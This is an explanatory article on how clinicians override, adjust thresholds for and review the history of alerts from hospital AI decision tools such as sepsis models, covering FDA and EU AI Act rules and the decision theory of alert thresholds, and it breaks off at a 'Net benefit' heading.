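# Clinician override, threshold adjustment and alert-history review in clinical AI decision tools

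## What are these controls, and who holds them?

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information, alerts or recommendations about a particular patient. The oldest and simplest kind warns a doctor that two drugs interact badly, or that the patient is allergic to a drug the doctor is about to prescribe. Newer kinds estimate how likely a patient is to deteriorate, suggest a dose or draft a discharge summary. Such software is now common in American hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) estimated from a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals that 81% used AI of some sort. About 70% used it to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness, and 54% used it for clinical decision support.

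People who describe these products as tools rather than decision-makers usually point to four controls. Transparency lets clinicians see the reasons behind an alert. Threshold adjustment changes the score at which the software alerts. An override is a clinician's recorded decision to act against an alert or recommendation. Alert-history review means examining the stored record of alerts, the scores behind them and what clinicians did in response. A hospital may have all four controls without using them, and using them may not make patients safer. A control described as "the clinician's" also often belongs to someone else.

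### Rules, learned models and language models

A fixed-rule alert fires when a patient meets conditions that somebody wrote down in advance. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a 285-bed community hospital in the north-eastern United States. It fired for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, whenever a patient met at least two criteria on a standard checklist of inflammation and showed one sign of failing organs. Anyone could check that logic by hand, but clinicians still found the alert irritating. One physician complained of prompts to reorder the same blood test every time someone opened the chart, even after a doctor had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis.

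The hospital switched that alert off and replaced it with a learned model, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). Its developers trained it on five years of records from three hospitals, and it learned from those records, rather than from a committee, which combinations of measurements tend to precede sepsis. TREWS gives a single risk score that isn't based on a short list of conditions. Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses who used it. Most could not explain how it differed from the old alert, and some believed that it still checked each value against a set limit, but this did not put them off using it.

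Language-model assistants are a third kind, and they produce text. In the 2025 survey, about a third of hospitals used generative AI to draft discharge summaries, and a similar share used it to summarise charts for nursing handover. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (Xie, Liu and He, 2026) reviews early examples from Japan and Taiwan. Both saved documentation time, and both needed staff to check for hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. The four controls fit these assistants much less well than they fit software that scores and alerts. A draft has no risk score, so there is no threshold to adjust. The closest thing to an override is deleting a sentence, which may not be recorded as a disagreement.

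Xie and colleagues distinguish bedside monitor alarms from decision-support alerts because the alarms come from a device attached to the patient and differ in their settings, urgency and responses.

### One patient, one warning

Sepsis kills roughly 11 million people a year worldwide, and fluids and antibiotics do more good the earlier they start, which is why there is interest in early warnings. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes one early warning model, COMPOSER, in enough detail to follow a patient through it. COMPOSER went live in two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health in December 2022.

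Suppose a 71-year-old woman comes into one of those departments with a cough and a low fever. Every hour, a computing platform collects her vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, existing illnesses and current drugs from the electronic health record. COMPOSER uses these data to score her risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours. If her data differ too much from the training cases, the software labels her "indeterminate", a feature the designers added to reduce false alarms.

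Mid-morning, her score crosses the threshold. The project team adjusted this threshold before she arrived, setting it at the level that should catch 80% of sepsis cases. Before launch, physicians also watched the model's output in a silent trial, with no alerts reaching the nurses, and the team changed the algorithm in response.

When a patient's score crosses the threshold, the software writes the score and the main factors behind it into her chart, but the alert appears only when a nurse opens the chart. The team chose nurses to receive the alerts because an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at a time and will rarely have the right chart open.

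The alert warns that the patient is at risk of severe sepsis and lists the main factors behind the prediction, perhaps a fast heart rate and an abnormal blood count. The nurse can see which measurements weighed most but not how the network combined them. TREWS had a similar display, with stars beside the most important values. To place the stars, its developers replaced each value with the population average and measured how much the predicted risk changed. Clinicians saw the stars but no numbers.

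Then the nurse responds, using whatever buttons the designers provided. COMPOSER had three: the nurse will notify a doctor immediately, sepsis treatment or work-up is already in progress, or the nurse suspects no infection. The first accepts the alert and the last overrides it. The middle one is awkward to classify, since the nurse agrees with the warning and has no use for it. Each answer also silences the alert for a while, for 8 hours after "no infection suspected" and 12 hours after the other two. If the nurse leaves the chart without choosing, the log shows "no acknowledgement". (TREWS had a different set: confirm, dismiss, or pause until more information comes in.)

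Finally, the system stores the event, and alert-history review uses that record. The San Diego team recalculated the model's accuracy every two weeks and used a dashboard to detect input data drifting outside the expected range. It also had a written plan to retrain the model if performance fell below set levels.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Three measures of accuracy come up often. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the software flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the software does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct.

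Earlier work reported a sensitivity of 80% and a positive predictive value of 20.1% at COMPOSER's chosen threshold. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 50 of them with sepsis, the software would flag 40 of the 50 and miss 10. With about a fifth of its alerts correct, it would produce 200 alerts, 160 of them false. The other 790 of the 950 patients without sepsis would trigger no alert, a specificity of about 83%. A bedside nurse gets a feel for only the positive predictive value, because missed patients produce no alert.

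The lower the chance that an alerted patient has the condition, the more patients staff must check to find each real case. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a test of an earlier sepsis model from the health record vendor Epic. The researchers found that an alerted patient had a 12% chance of having sepsis, so staff would have to evaluate about eight patients to find one case.

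Numbers like that contribute to alert fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many unhelpful alerts. In *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations*, a report for a US government health agency, Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2024) warn that clinicians worn down by irrelevant messages may dismiss a useful one by accident. Automation bias is the opposite problem, a tendency to follow a machine's suggestion, or to miss what the machine did not flag, without enough checking. In *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems*, Parsons, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2025) count both accepting a false alarm and accepting a false all-clear as over-reliance. Several of the clinicians who used TREWS worried that colleagues would let the tool lead and stop assessing patients themselves. Both problems weaken all four controls, because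 the controls depend on human attention.

### Who holds each control

Override is the control that most clearly belongs to the bedside clinician, but vendors and hospitals design how it works. The health-data standards body HL7 publishes CDS Hooks, a specification for passing decision-support messages between a vendor's service and a hospital's record system. Under it, the vendor may supply a list of reasons for overriding, and the record system may add its own or allow a dismissal without a reason. Hospitals also choose between a soft stop, which the clinician can override, and a hard stop, which the clinician who receives it cannot. The specification also lets a service propose a change, such as an update to an order, that the record system can apply automatically without showing a clinician a message.

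Clinicians usually have less direct control over the alert threshold. MedCity News (2021) reported that Epic's software recalculated its sepsis score every 15 minutes and that hospitals chose which score would trigger an alert. In a statement that appears in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic defended the model by saying that each health system should choose the cut-off, which determines the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms, and may want different settings for different kinds of staff. Clinicians at the TREWS hospital did have a say in how sensitive the alert should be, and at their request the developers delayed it until a patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. But they got this change by talking to the deployment team rather than by changing a setting themselves during a shift.

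In some products, the vendor sets the alert threshold. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) cleared a sepsis device from Bayesian Health in April 2026. It uses 115 items from a patient's record to produce one flag, "Sepsis Risk High", with a summary of the factors that may have contributed. From the flag alone, a doctor cannot tell a patient who barely crossed the threshold from one far beyond it. An older cleared product, Sepsis ImmunoScore, does show a score, but according to Innolitics' summary of its FDA file, a locked algorithm also sorts each patient into one of four risk categories. The vendor sets the boundary between "Medium" and "High", though a hospital can decide what its staff should do for a patient in the "High" category.

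The vendor also has most of the control over transparency, though the hospital's record system can further limit what clinicians see. The HL7 specification requires a one-sentence summary but makes the detailed explanation optional, and for non-urgent messages the record system may hide the explanation until someone clicks to see it. Clinicians control only whether they read it. At the TREWS hospital, they lacked the time to explore the more advanced features, including the importance markings.

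Alert history may not exist. Henry and colleagues could not compare TREWS with the rule-based alert it replaced because they had no records of the old alerts. Where records do exist, the hospital and the vendor may hold different versions. Under the HL7 specification, a record system can tell the vendor that a clinician accepted or overrode a message. It does not report messages the clinician ignored, partly because the clinician might still return to them, so a vendor that relies on this feedback alone will not know about them.

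Inside the hospital, oversight tends to fall to committees and managers. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report who was accountable for evaluating predictive AI at the hospitals that used it in 2024:

| Accountable for evaluation | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|
| A committee or task force for predictive AI | 66% |
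| Division or department leaders | 60% |
| Clinical decision support committee | 56% |
| A designated senior executive | 55% |
| IT staff | 41% |

Three-quarters of the hospitals named more than one of these. The survey is only a rough guide to who sets a model's threshold, because evaluating a model is a different job. It has no category for bedside clinicians, some of whom want a role in these decisions. *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026) features an interview with the chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, who argues for such a role and discusses sepsis alerts as part of that case.

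*From scanner to scalpel*, a September 2026 paper on AI in radiology and neurosurgery, notes that clinicians remain professionally responsible when AI enters the decision, even though responsibility for an error may be shared among clinicians, institutions, vendors and developers. The nurse in San Diego is responsible for how they respond to an alert, although other people chose its timing, cut-off, wording and buttons.

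### Overriding an alert and not answering it

An override is a recorded decision, while a non-response is an alert that a clinician closed, ignored or never saw, with no decision recorded. Studies often count the two together, so some of the most striking figures about clinicians "rejecting" software consist mostly of non-responses. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, an October 2026 article, reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023, which leaves no recorded judgement on the other 87%. An emergency physician in one of the studies that Parsons and colleagues reviewed said of a sepsis score that "most of us ignore it", because it did not help with what to do next. A count of overrides would miss that serious criticism of the score.

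The count also depends on how long after an alert it is taken. Across five hospitals, clinicians eventually entered an evaluation for 89% of TREWS alerts, but for only 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. Nearly half the alerts therefore look ignored after one hour, compared with 11% once all evaluations are in.

Neither an override nor a non-response shows by itself that care was unsafe. Xie and colleagues stress that an override does not necessarily mean fatigue, inattention or danger, since the alert may be a duplicate or the clinician may know of a good reason for an exception. Boxwala and colleagues sorted the reasons for overrides into six groups: the advice does not fit the patient, it comes at the wrong time or reaches the wrong person, the clinician doubts the evidence, the clinician fears a bad outcome, the patient does not want to follow the advice, or following it is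 impractical. Their more mundane examples include software recommending a colonoscopy that the patient has already had at another hospital, and an alert firing before the doctor has met the patient.

An alert that nobody responds to is even harder to interpret. If the invented patient's doctor had started antibiotics a few minutes before the alert appeared, the nurse might well have closed the chart without pressing a button. The log would show the same entry, "no acknowledgement", if the nurse had been too busy to read the alert. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to check the chart to find out what happened to the patient.

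## Why are these controls thought to keep AI a tool?

Clinical software is usually considered a tool because a clinician decides what to do with its output. There are four arguments for keeping the clinician in that position: clinicians have information the software lacks, someone has to be able to stop errors, choices between harms belong to patients and the people treating them, and someone must answer for the result. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have drawn on these arguments, but their laws protect some of the controls far better than others.

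### The case for a clinician who can refuse

Software works from what the record contains. COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis model, could not take into account that a patient looked much better than she had an hour earlier, or that her family said she always breathed like that. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance on which software it regulates, assumes that a clinician will weigh the software's recommendation alongside other facts about the patient.

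However, the software also has information that the clinician lacks, because a busy emergency physician does not recalculate every patient's risk each hour. A clinician who overrides an alert on a general impression may discard better information than they add. The argument therefore supports giving clinicians a way to contribute what the record leaves out. It does not show that their final judgement will be better than the software's, and it weakens as records become more complete.

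The argument about errors starts with software faults, which can repeat across every patient the software handles. *Genetic database software as medical devices* (Thorogood, Touré and colleagues, 2018) gives the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose defective software caused several fatal overdoses, as an example of what traditionally worried regulators most. Decision support puts a person between the program and the patient. That person may catch the fault, but only if they see the output, have time to act on it and can tell that it is wrong.

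The first of those conditions isn't met when the software misses a patient, since nobody can override an alert that never appeared. One remedy is to continue ordinary care whether or not there is an alert. *An Overview of Clinical Decision Support Software* (Friedman, 2024) reproduces the US regulation for software that flags urgent scans. Such software may notify a specialist early, but it may not remove any scan from the reading queue, and standard care remains the default for every patient. If the software misses a bleed, a radiologist still reads the scan, only without the early warning. Sepsis models have no equivalent queue, so catching the patients they miss depends on nurses and doctors continuing to make their own assessments, which several TREWS users feared their colleagues would stop doing.

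Some disagreements with software are about which risks to accept rather than about facts. A model can estimate a patient's chance of dying after a lung transplant, but the estimate does not settle whether she should accept that chance. FDA's guidance gives nearly the same example, describing software that estimates deaths and complications at 90 days and one year to support a shared decision. This argument would hold even if the model were perfectly accurate, so it is the most durable of the four. But it gives the authority to the patient, and a clinician's override can go against her wishes as easily as the software's recommendation can. Whoever sets an alert threshold also decides part of the trade-off between harms before the patient arrives.

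Another reason is that someone must answer for the outcome. Friedman, who works for the device maker Beckman Coulter, collected the official statements of intended use for several AI products that FDA had authorised. The earliest he found with a relevant qualification dates from 2014. The wording varies, but they all leave the decision with the user. The statement for CLEWICU, a prediction product, includes a warning to clinicians not to base any treatment decision on its predictions alone. Friedman thinks this probably reflects the limits of FDA's authority, because the states, not FDA, regulate the practice of medicine.

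However, clinicians can be held responsible for parts of a tool they do not control. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a legal analysis of flawed decision support, argues that in Australia the clinician's independent decision helps to shield software developers from regulators. Australia's device regulator exempts some software from registration if it only supports a health professional's decisions, does not process images or signals from other devices, and is not meant to replace clinical judgement. It seems fair to hold the nurse in San Diego responsible for pressing the wrong button, but much less fair to hold the same nurse responsible for a threshold that the project team expected to miss one sepsis case in five.

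### From "competent human intervention" to the Cures Act

FDA took up the idea of a human check early, mainly as a reason to leave software alone. In September 1987 it published a draft policy on computer products. Watson, Chapman and colleagues (2023), in *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics*, list the four kinds of product that the draft excused from registration and from notifying FDA before sale:

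- general-purpose products
- products that licensed practitioners made for use in their own practice
- products for teaching and non-clinical research
- products that gave an opportunity for "competent human intervention"

A product that left no room for such intervention did require notification.

FDA's *Medical Devices; Medical Software Devices; Notice of Public Workshop* (1996) quotes a second draft, from 1989, that said more about what the phrase meant. Under that draft, the agency would not actively oversee certain software if its makers intended "competent human intervention before any impact on human health occurs". The draft gave the example of a clinician using judgement and experience to check and interpret the output.

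FDA also had a practical motive, because it needed a principled way to decide which medical software to exempt from device rules. At a January 1996 workshop on computer-aided diagnosis, summarised in FDA (1996), agency official Harvey Rudolph said that applying every device rule to all medical software would put a tremendous burden on the agency and on medicine. He suggested judging risk by factors including the seriousness of the disease, how soon someone would use the information and how clear the algorithm was. The last two factors are still central to FDA's approach thirty years later.

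Another speaker at the workshop showed why it matters that the clinician is "competent". Mark Massi, from the FDA division that reviewed heart devices, discussed machines that interpret electrocardiograms. His division would worry less about an algorithm's performance if the algorithm used traditional measurements and an appropriate physician read the result afterwards. But general clinicians used these machines too, and the division did not assume that every doctor would catch every mistake, so it routinely asked for performance statistics on every interpretation a machine could give.

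In a July 1996 notice, FDA expressed doubts about the principle itself, reporting that software had become so complex that it was increasingly hard to decide when practitioners understood it well enough to notice a significant error. This is the main weakness in the argument about stopping errors, and FDA identified it long before hospitals used machine-learning models like COMPOSER. According to FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022), the agency withdrew the draft policy in 2005 because it no longer adequately covered the range and complexity of medical software.

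Congress then wrote a version of the idea into law. The 21st Century Cures Act, enacted on 13 December 2016, removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. In its drafts, FDA had considered whether a competent person could intervene. Congress also required that the maker intend that person to be able to review the reasons for a recommendation, so letting a clinician only accept or refuse it would no longer be enough.

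### Four conditions for exemption

Software is exempt from device regulation under the Cures Act only if it meets all four of the Act's criteria. FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in guidance revised on 6 January 2026 and reissued with a small correction on 29 January. The guidance shows developers where the agency intends to act, but it is not binding. The examples here come from FDA.

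| Criterion | What the software must do | Example that meets it | Example that fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inputs it must avoid | Not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns from monitoring equipment | Using a single blood glucose result | Analysing readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
| 2. Inputs it may use | Work from recognised medical information, about the patient or in general | Using a radiologist's written report | Using genetic data with no established relevance to the recommendation |
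| 3. Recommendations | Support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement | A ranked list of treatments for atrial fibrillation | An insulin-dose calculator for patients |
| 4. Independent review | Let the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it | Treatment options for kidney failure, matched to published guidelines | An alarm for sepsis or stroke |

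Software with a medical purpose that fails a criterion is a medical device. It can still be legal, but FDA can require evidence about it before sale. If clinicians can really check the software's advice, FDA does not need to check the product first, so clinician control is partly a way for American developers to avoid regulation.

FDA accepts that no sharp line separates single from continuous measurements. It generally treats vital signs from separate clinical visits as ordinary medical information, but it counts hourly pulse and oxygen readings as a pattern when software uses them to detect that a patient is deteriorating.

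FDA's examples of exempt software include warnings about drug interactions and allergies, provided that clinicians can review the basis for them. But the guidance lists as a device any software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and notifies a professional. So for sepsis alerts, one of the best-known uses of predictive AI in hospitals, FDA does not accept a clinician's ability to review the alert as a sufficient safeguard.

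### What a clinician must be able to review

The independent-review criterion is the closest that US law comes to requiring transparency. FDA recommends that developers disclose four sorts of information, in the software or its labelling:

- the product's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the medical information it uses, why that information matters, and how good the data need to be
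- a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the algorithm, including the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies
- facts about the particular patient, including anything missing or unexpected in the data, that help the professional judge the recommendation

Developers may use another approach if it also lets a professional independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. They don't have to publish their code, but FDA wants an adequate explanation even when the software is complex or proprietary.

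In one of FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram fails even though its developer discloses quite a lot. The decision isn't urgent, and the developer trained the software on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and provides a summary of its performance. But the developer does not properly disclose which information the software takes from the patient's record. Clinicians also can't find out whether the developer tested the software on separate data, how the cases varied by site, breast density or ethnicity, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. Without those details, they can't judge whether the result applies to their patient.

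An official said at a town hall in March 2026 that a function using a large language model may meet the criterion if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). He did not explain how a developer could show this for a model that writes a fluent justification after each answer. Lawyers at Covington had noted in January that the guidance does not directly address AI-enabled products.

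More disclosure can also make review harder. In the 2026 revision, FDA added advice to put the most relevant information first and avoid overloading the user. That fits the experience at the TREWS hospital, where clinicians had no time for the importance markings. FDA says some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis in practice, but at the town hall it had no specific recommendations on how to design these tests. A developer can therefore satisfy the criterion by showing that clinicians are able to review the basis, and the guidance sets no minimum for how much they actually review.

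### Why urgent software fails

Software for urgent, critical decisions fails the independent-review criterion no matter how much its developer discloses. FDA's reasons are that a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation, and that automation bias gets worse when people have no time to consider anything else.

FDA has not said exactly how urgent a prediction must be before it regulates the software. It does not plan to enforce device rules against software that estimates a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, but it will regulate the same software if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. In March, however, FDA said that some software predicting harm within 24 hours could still avoid regulation, and that use in acute care does not by itself determine whether software is regulated.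 Covington had already pointed out that the guidance does not define "time critical." A developer whose software predicts which ward patients will deteriorate by the next day may need to ask FDA whether the device rules apply.

The guidance's treatment of urgency has been controversial for years. In the 2022 version, FDA treated urgency as a reason for software to fail the criterion on recommendations. Friedman describes a February 2023 petition that asked the agency to withdraw that version. One complaint in it was that urgency, if it mattered at all, belonged under the independent-review criterion, which a highly transparent manufacturer might be able to meet. FDA moved urgency to that criterion in 2026 but kept the result the same, because it still holds that transparency doesn't help a clinician who has no time to use it.

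*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, written by lawyers at Cooley, a firm that advises life-science companies, argues that FDA has very little evidence for its concern about automation bias. It says that physicians make critical decisions under time pressure throughout their careers, and that FDA supports its concern with a single 2004 paper from an aeronautics institute, published before smartphones were widespread.

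The criticism of the evidence is fair, because a conference paper from aeronautics can't show how large the effect is among nurses and doctors, or how short a deadline must be to cause it. The remark about smartphones is less convincing, because familiarity with technology could as easily increase people's trust in it as reduce it. FDA's other reason does not depend on psychology, because a nurse with two minutes to respond does not have time to read a validation study.

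A better reply to FDA is that the nurse shouldn't have to review all of this information at the bedside. Most of what the agency wants disclosed is the same for every patient, so staff could learn it in training and review only the facts about the individual patient during care. Neither the guidance nor its critics offer evidence on how well that would work.

### One recommendation instead of a list

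The biggest change in 2026 concerned software that gives a single answer. Under the 2022 guidance, FDA expected exempt software to offer a list of options, on the theory that choosing from a list leaves the decision with the clinician. According to Covington, developers therefore seemed to need several options for every situation, even when only one made medical sense.

FDA now says it will not enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic and software that sends a patient with chronic back pain either to conservative treatment or to a surgeon. At the town hall, FDA confirmed the same policy covers a single risk score where one is clinically appropriate.

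FDA has promised restraint, but it still thinks that single-answer software fails the criterion on recommendations. The software therefore legally remains a device, and the agency could change its mind. Cooley describes such software as potentially "non-device", which goes further than the guidance. Covington is more careful and adds that FDA has not explained how developers should decide when only one recommendation is appropriate.

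The change also makes the override more important. A doctor who sees a ranked list of five antibiotics has to make an active choice, even if most doctors choose the first. A doctor who sees a single suggestion can accept it with little thought, and the decision stays with them only if they are ready to refuse. Longer lists are not obviously safer, though, since a developer can pad them with options that nobody would pick.

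### The powers that Article 14 describes

European law deals with human control more directly. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. So far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor how it is working
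- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority matters because a nurse may have an override button but lack the standing to disagree with a senior doctor who trusts the software.

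With a sepsis alert, some of these powers are easier to provide than others. A dismiss button lets a nurse disregard an alert, but the nurse probably can't stop the model across the hospital, so someone else would need that power. Stopping the model safely also takes planning if staff have come to depend on its warnings. Awareness of automation bias is even harder to build into a product. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but people may learn to close it as they do other messages.

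The EU's AI Act will apply to much of the software that US law exempts. Thorogood and colleagues report that the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that software which uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions is a medical device, whereas FDA lists drug-interaction warnings as exempt. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that European rules place software that informs diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa, a middle risk class, by default, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. Lawyers at Taylor Wessing note that devices which an outside body must assess automatically count as high-risk AI, and that these make up the vast majority of AI medical devices.

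These duties do not apply to medical devices yet. They were due to start for these devices on 2 August 2027, but in July 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the date to 2 August 2028. According to Taylor Wessing, the lawmakers accepted that the necessary technical standards, guidance and assessment bodies were not ready.

Older products may be exempt for longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that if a manufacturer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hospital could therefore buy a clinical AI system in 2029 that was not designed to satisfy Article 14.

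A separate reform could reduce the Act's role in medicine. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making the medical-device rules the main framework for these products, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee kept most of the proposal but made some changes. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), a September press release, Germany's association of technical inspection bodies warned that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act. Its members have a stake in the outcome because they earn money by testing and certifying products.

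### No duty to provide an adjustable threshold

None of these laws requires developers to let anyone change the score at which software raises an alert. The Cures Act does not mention thresholds. In its guidance, FDA asks developers to explain a recommendation, but not to make its trigger adjustable. The closest example in the guidance is software that flags test results outside a normal range that the laboratory or clinician has set in advance. Article 14 covers understanding, overriding and stopping a system, but not adjusting its threshold. A European provider could offer an adjustable threshold as one way to support oversight, or lock the threshold and rely on those other powers.

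The laws treat the remaining controls unevenly. FDA covers transparency in detail but says little about how a clinician should reject a recommendation, beyond describing some outputs as drafts for a professional to review, revise and finalise. The AI Act explicitly names the power to override and covers record-keeping in separate articles.

Leaving thresholds out of these laws is a problem because an override corrects only one alert for one patient. If most of a model's alerts are false, dismissing them does not prevent more false alerts the next day. Only someone with access to the threshold or the model can do that. A threshold that every user could change would make a product's tested accuracy hard to rely on, which is a reason to decide who may adjust it and how they should test the change, rather than to leave thresholds out. These laws do not address either question.

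### A power that nobody uses

The main objection is that a formal power to overrule software means little if nobody uses it. If a clinician approves every recommendation, the software in effect decides. How far software influences clinicians depends on how they behave, but FDA's test depends on what the developer intends and discloses, so it is poorly suited to detecting such routine approval. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* raises the same difficulty with European device law, which uses intended purpose to distinguish software that informs a decision from software that drives one.

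The EU's Court of Justice faced a similar problem outside medicine in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender rejected a woman's loan application after receiving her SCHUFA score. She asked the agency to explain the score and delete data she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but would not reveal how it weighted the data. It argued that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

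European data-protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The Court held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, involving a member of the lender's staff might have been enough to keep the case outside the rule. The Court reasoned that this would also leave a gap in people's protection, because the scoring agency could say it decided nothing and the bank could not explain how the score worked.

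The reasoning in SCHUFA carries over to hospitals more easily than the ruling itself, which concerned credit. A sepsis alert that prompts a blood test may not affect a patient seriously enough for the rule to apply. A nurse can also examine the patient, whereas a bank may know little about an applicant beyond the file. The parallel is closer for a score that controls access to something scarce, such as an intensive-care bed, if staff follow it almost every time. Applying the SCHUFA reasoning there would mean looking at what usually happens after a low score, regardless of how the tool's label describes the role of clinical judgement.

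A low override rate does not prove that clinicians have stopped thinking, though. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 10 are wrong. An ideal clinician would override only those 10, a rate of 1%. A clinician who accepted everything would have a rate of 0%. A third, who overrode 10 sound recommendations and accepted the 10 wrong ones, would also have a rate of 1% but would do more harm than the one who accepted everything. Because the rates barely differ, testing whether the power to override is real requires finding the 10 wrong recommendations and checking what clinicians did with them.

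## What changes when a threshold is moved?

Raising an alert threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real cases, and lowering it does the opposite. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has to judge how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm, and can't do so from patient data alone.

### Two settings for one sepsis model

Suppose a hospital's software scores 2,000 patients, of whom 100 have sepsis. The hospital is choosing between two thresholds.

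| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 80% | 95% |
| Sepsis patients flagged | 80 | 60 |
| Sepsis patients missed | 20 | 40 |
| False alarms | 380 | 95 |
| Total alerts | 460 | 155 |
| Positive predictive value | 17% | 39% |

Raising the threshold prevents 285 false alarms but causes 20 more patients to be missed. Nurses would probably welcome the change because the share of correct alerts more than doubles, but they would be much less likely to notice the additional missed patients.

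Raising the threshold avoids about 14 false alarms for each extra patient missed (285 divided by 20). The higher threshold is therefore better only if one missed patient matters less than about 14 false alarms. A hospital that considers a missed patient as bad as 50 false alarms should keep the lower threshold.

Doctors may already be treating some of the 20 patients, so not all of them would go untreated. If staff would have spotted half of the 20 unaided, the higher threshold deprives only 10 patients of an early warning, and the number of false alarms avoided for each of those patients doubles to about 28. A false alarm may also do more harm when staff have already started ignoring alerts.

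### The rule for choosing

The same reasoning gives a rule for a single patient. Let p be the patient's probability of sepsis, C_FP the cost of a false alarm (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of a miss (a false negative). "Cost" here covers any harm, not just money. An alert is a mistake only if the patient does not have sepsis, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Staying silent is a mistake only if the patient does have sepsis, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Alerting is the better choice when

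(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is as bad as 14.25 false alarms, the cut-off is 1 / 15.25, or about 6.6%. In the worked example, raising the threshold removes the alert from 305 patients, of whom 20, also 6.6%, have sepsis. Those 305 alerts are worth keeping only if a 6.6% chance of sepsis is enough to justify an alert.

Medicine had a version of this rule by 1980, when Pauker and Kassirer published *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the same formula with different letters. Its treatment threshold is 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, stated the general principle for machine learning,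 which is to predict the class with the lowest expected cost.

Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds, one for ordering a test and a higher one for treating without waiting for a test. The distinction matters for sepsis software because most alerts prompt a nurse to check the patient, which is much less burdensome than a course of antibiotics. It can therefore make sense to alert at a probability far too low to justify treatment.

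The rule also works in reverse, so a person's values can be inferred from the threshold they choose. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were 20% or more. He is implicitly treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

Developers sometimes try to avoid this question by choosing the threshold that maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, advise against this because the index assumes that sensitivity and specificity are equally important, which is almost never true in medicine. In the sepsis example, the index is 0.60 at the lower threshold and 0.55 at the higher one, so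 a developer using it would choose the lower. Because there are 19 patients without sepsis for every patient with it, this choice treats one miss as equal to 19 false alarms. If sepsis became rarer, that number would rise, even though the harm from each mistake had not changed.

The index is still used in sepsis research. In *Is it Beneficial to Use Different Thresholds Over Time for Early Prediction*, Hong, Choo and colleagues (2024) used it to choose a separate threshold for each of the four hours before sepsis began. Most of them work for the company that makes the model they studied. The separate thresholds produced 456 more true positives in the final hour than a single threshold of 0.07. A hospital couldn't use the method as it stands, because nobody knows in advance when a patient's sepsis will begin, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge.

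### Net benefit

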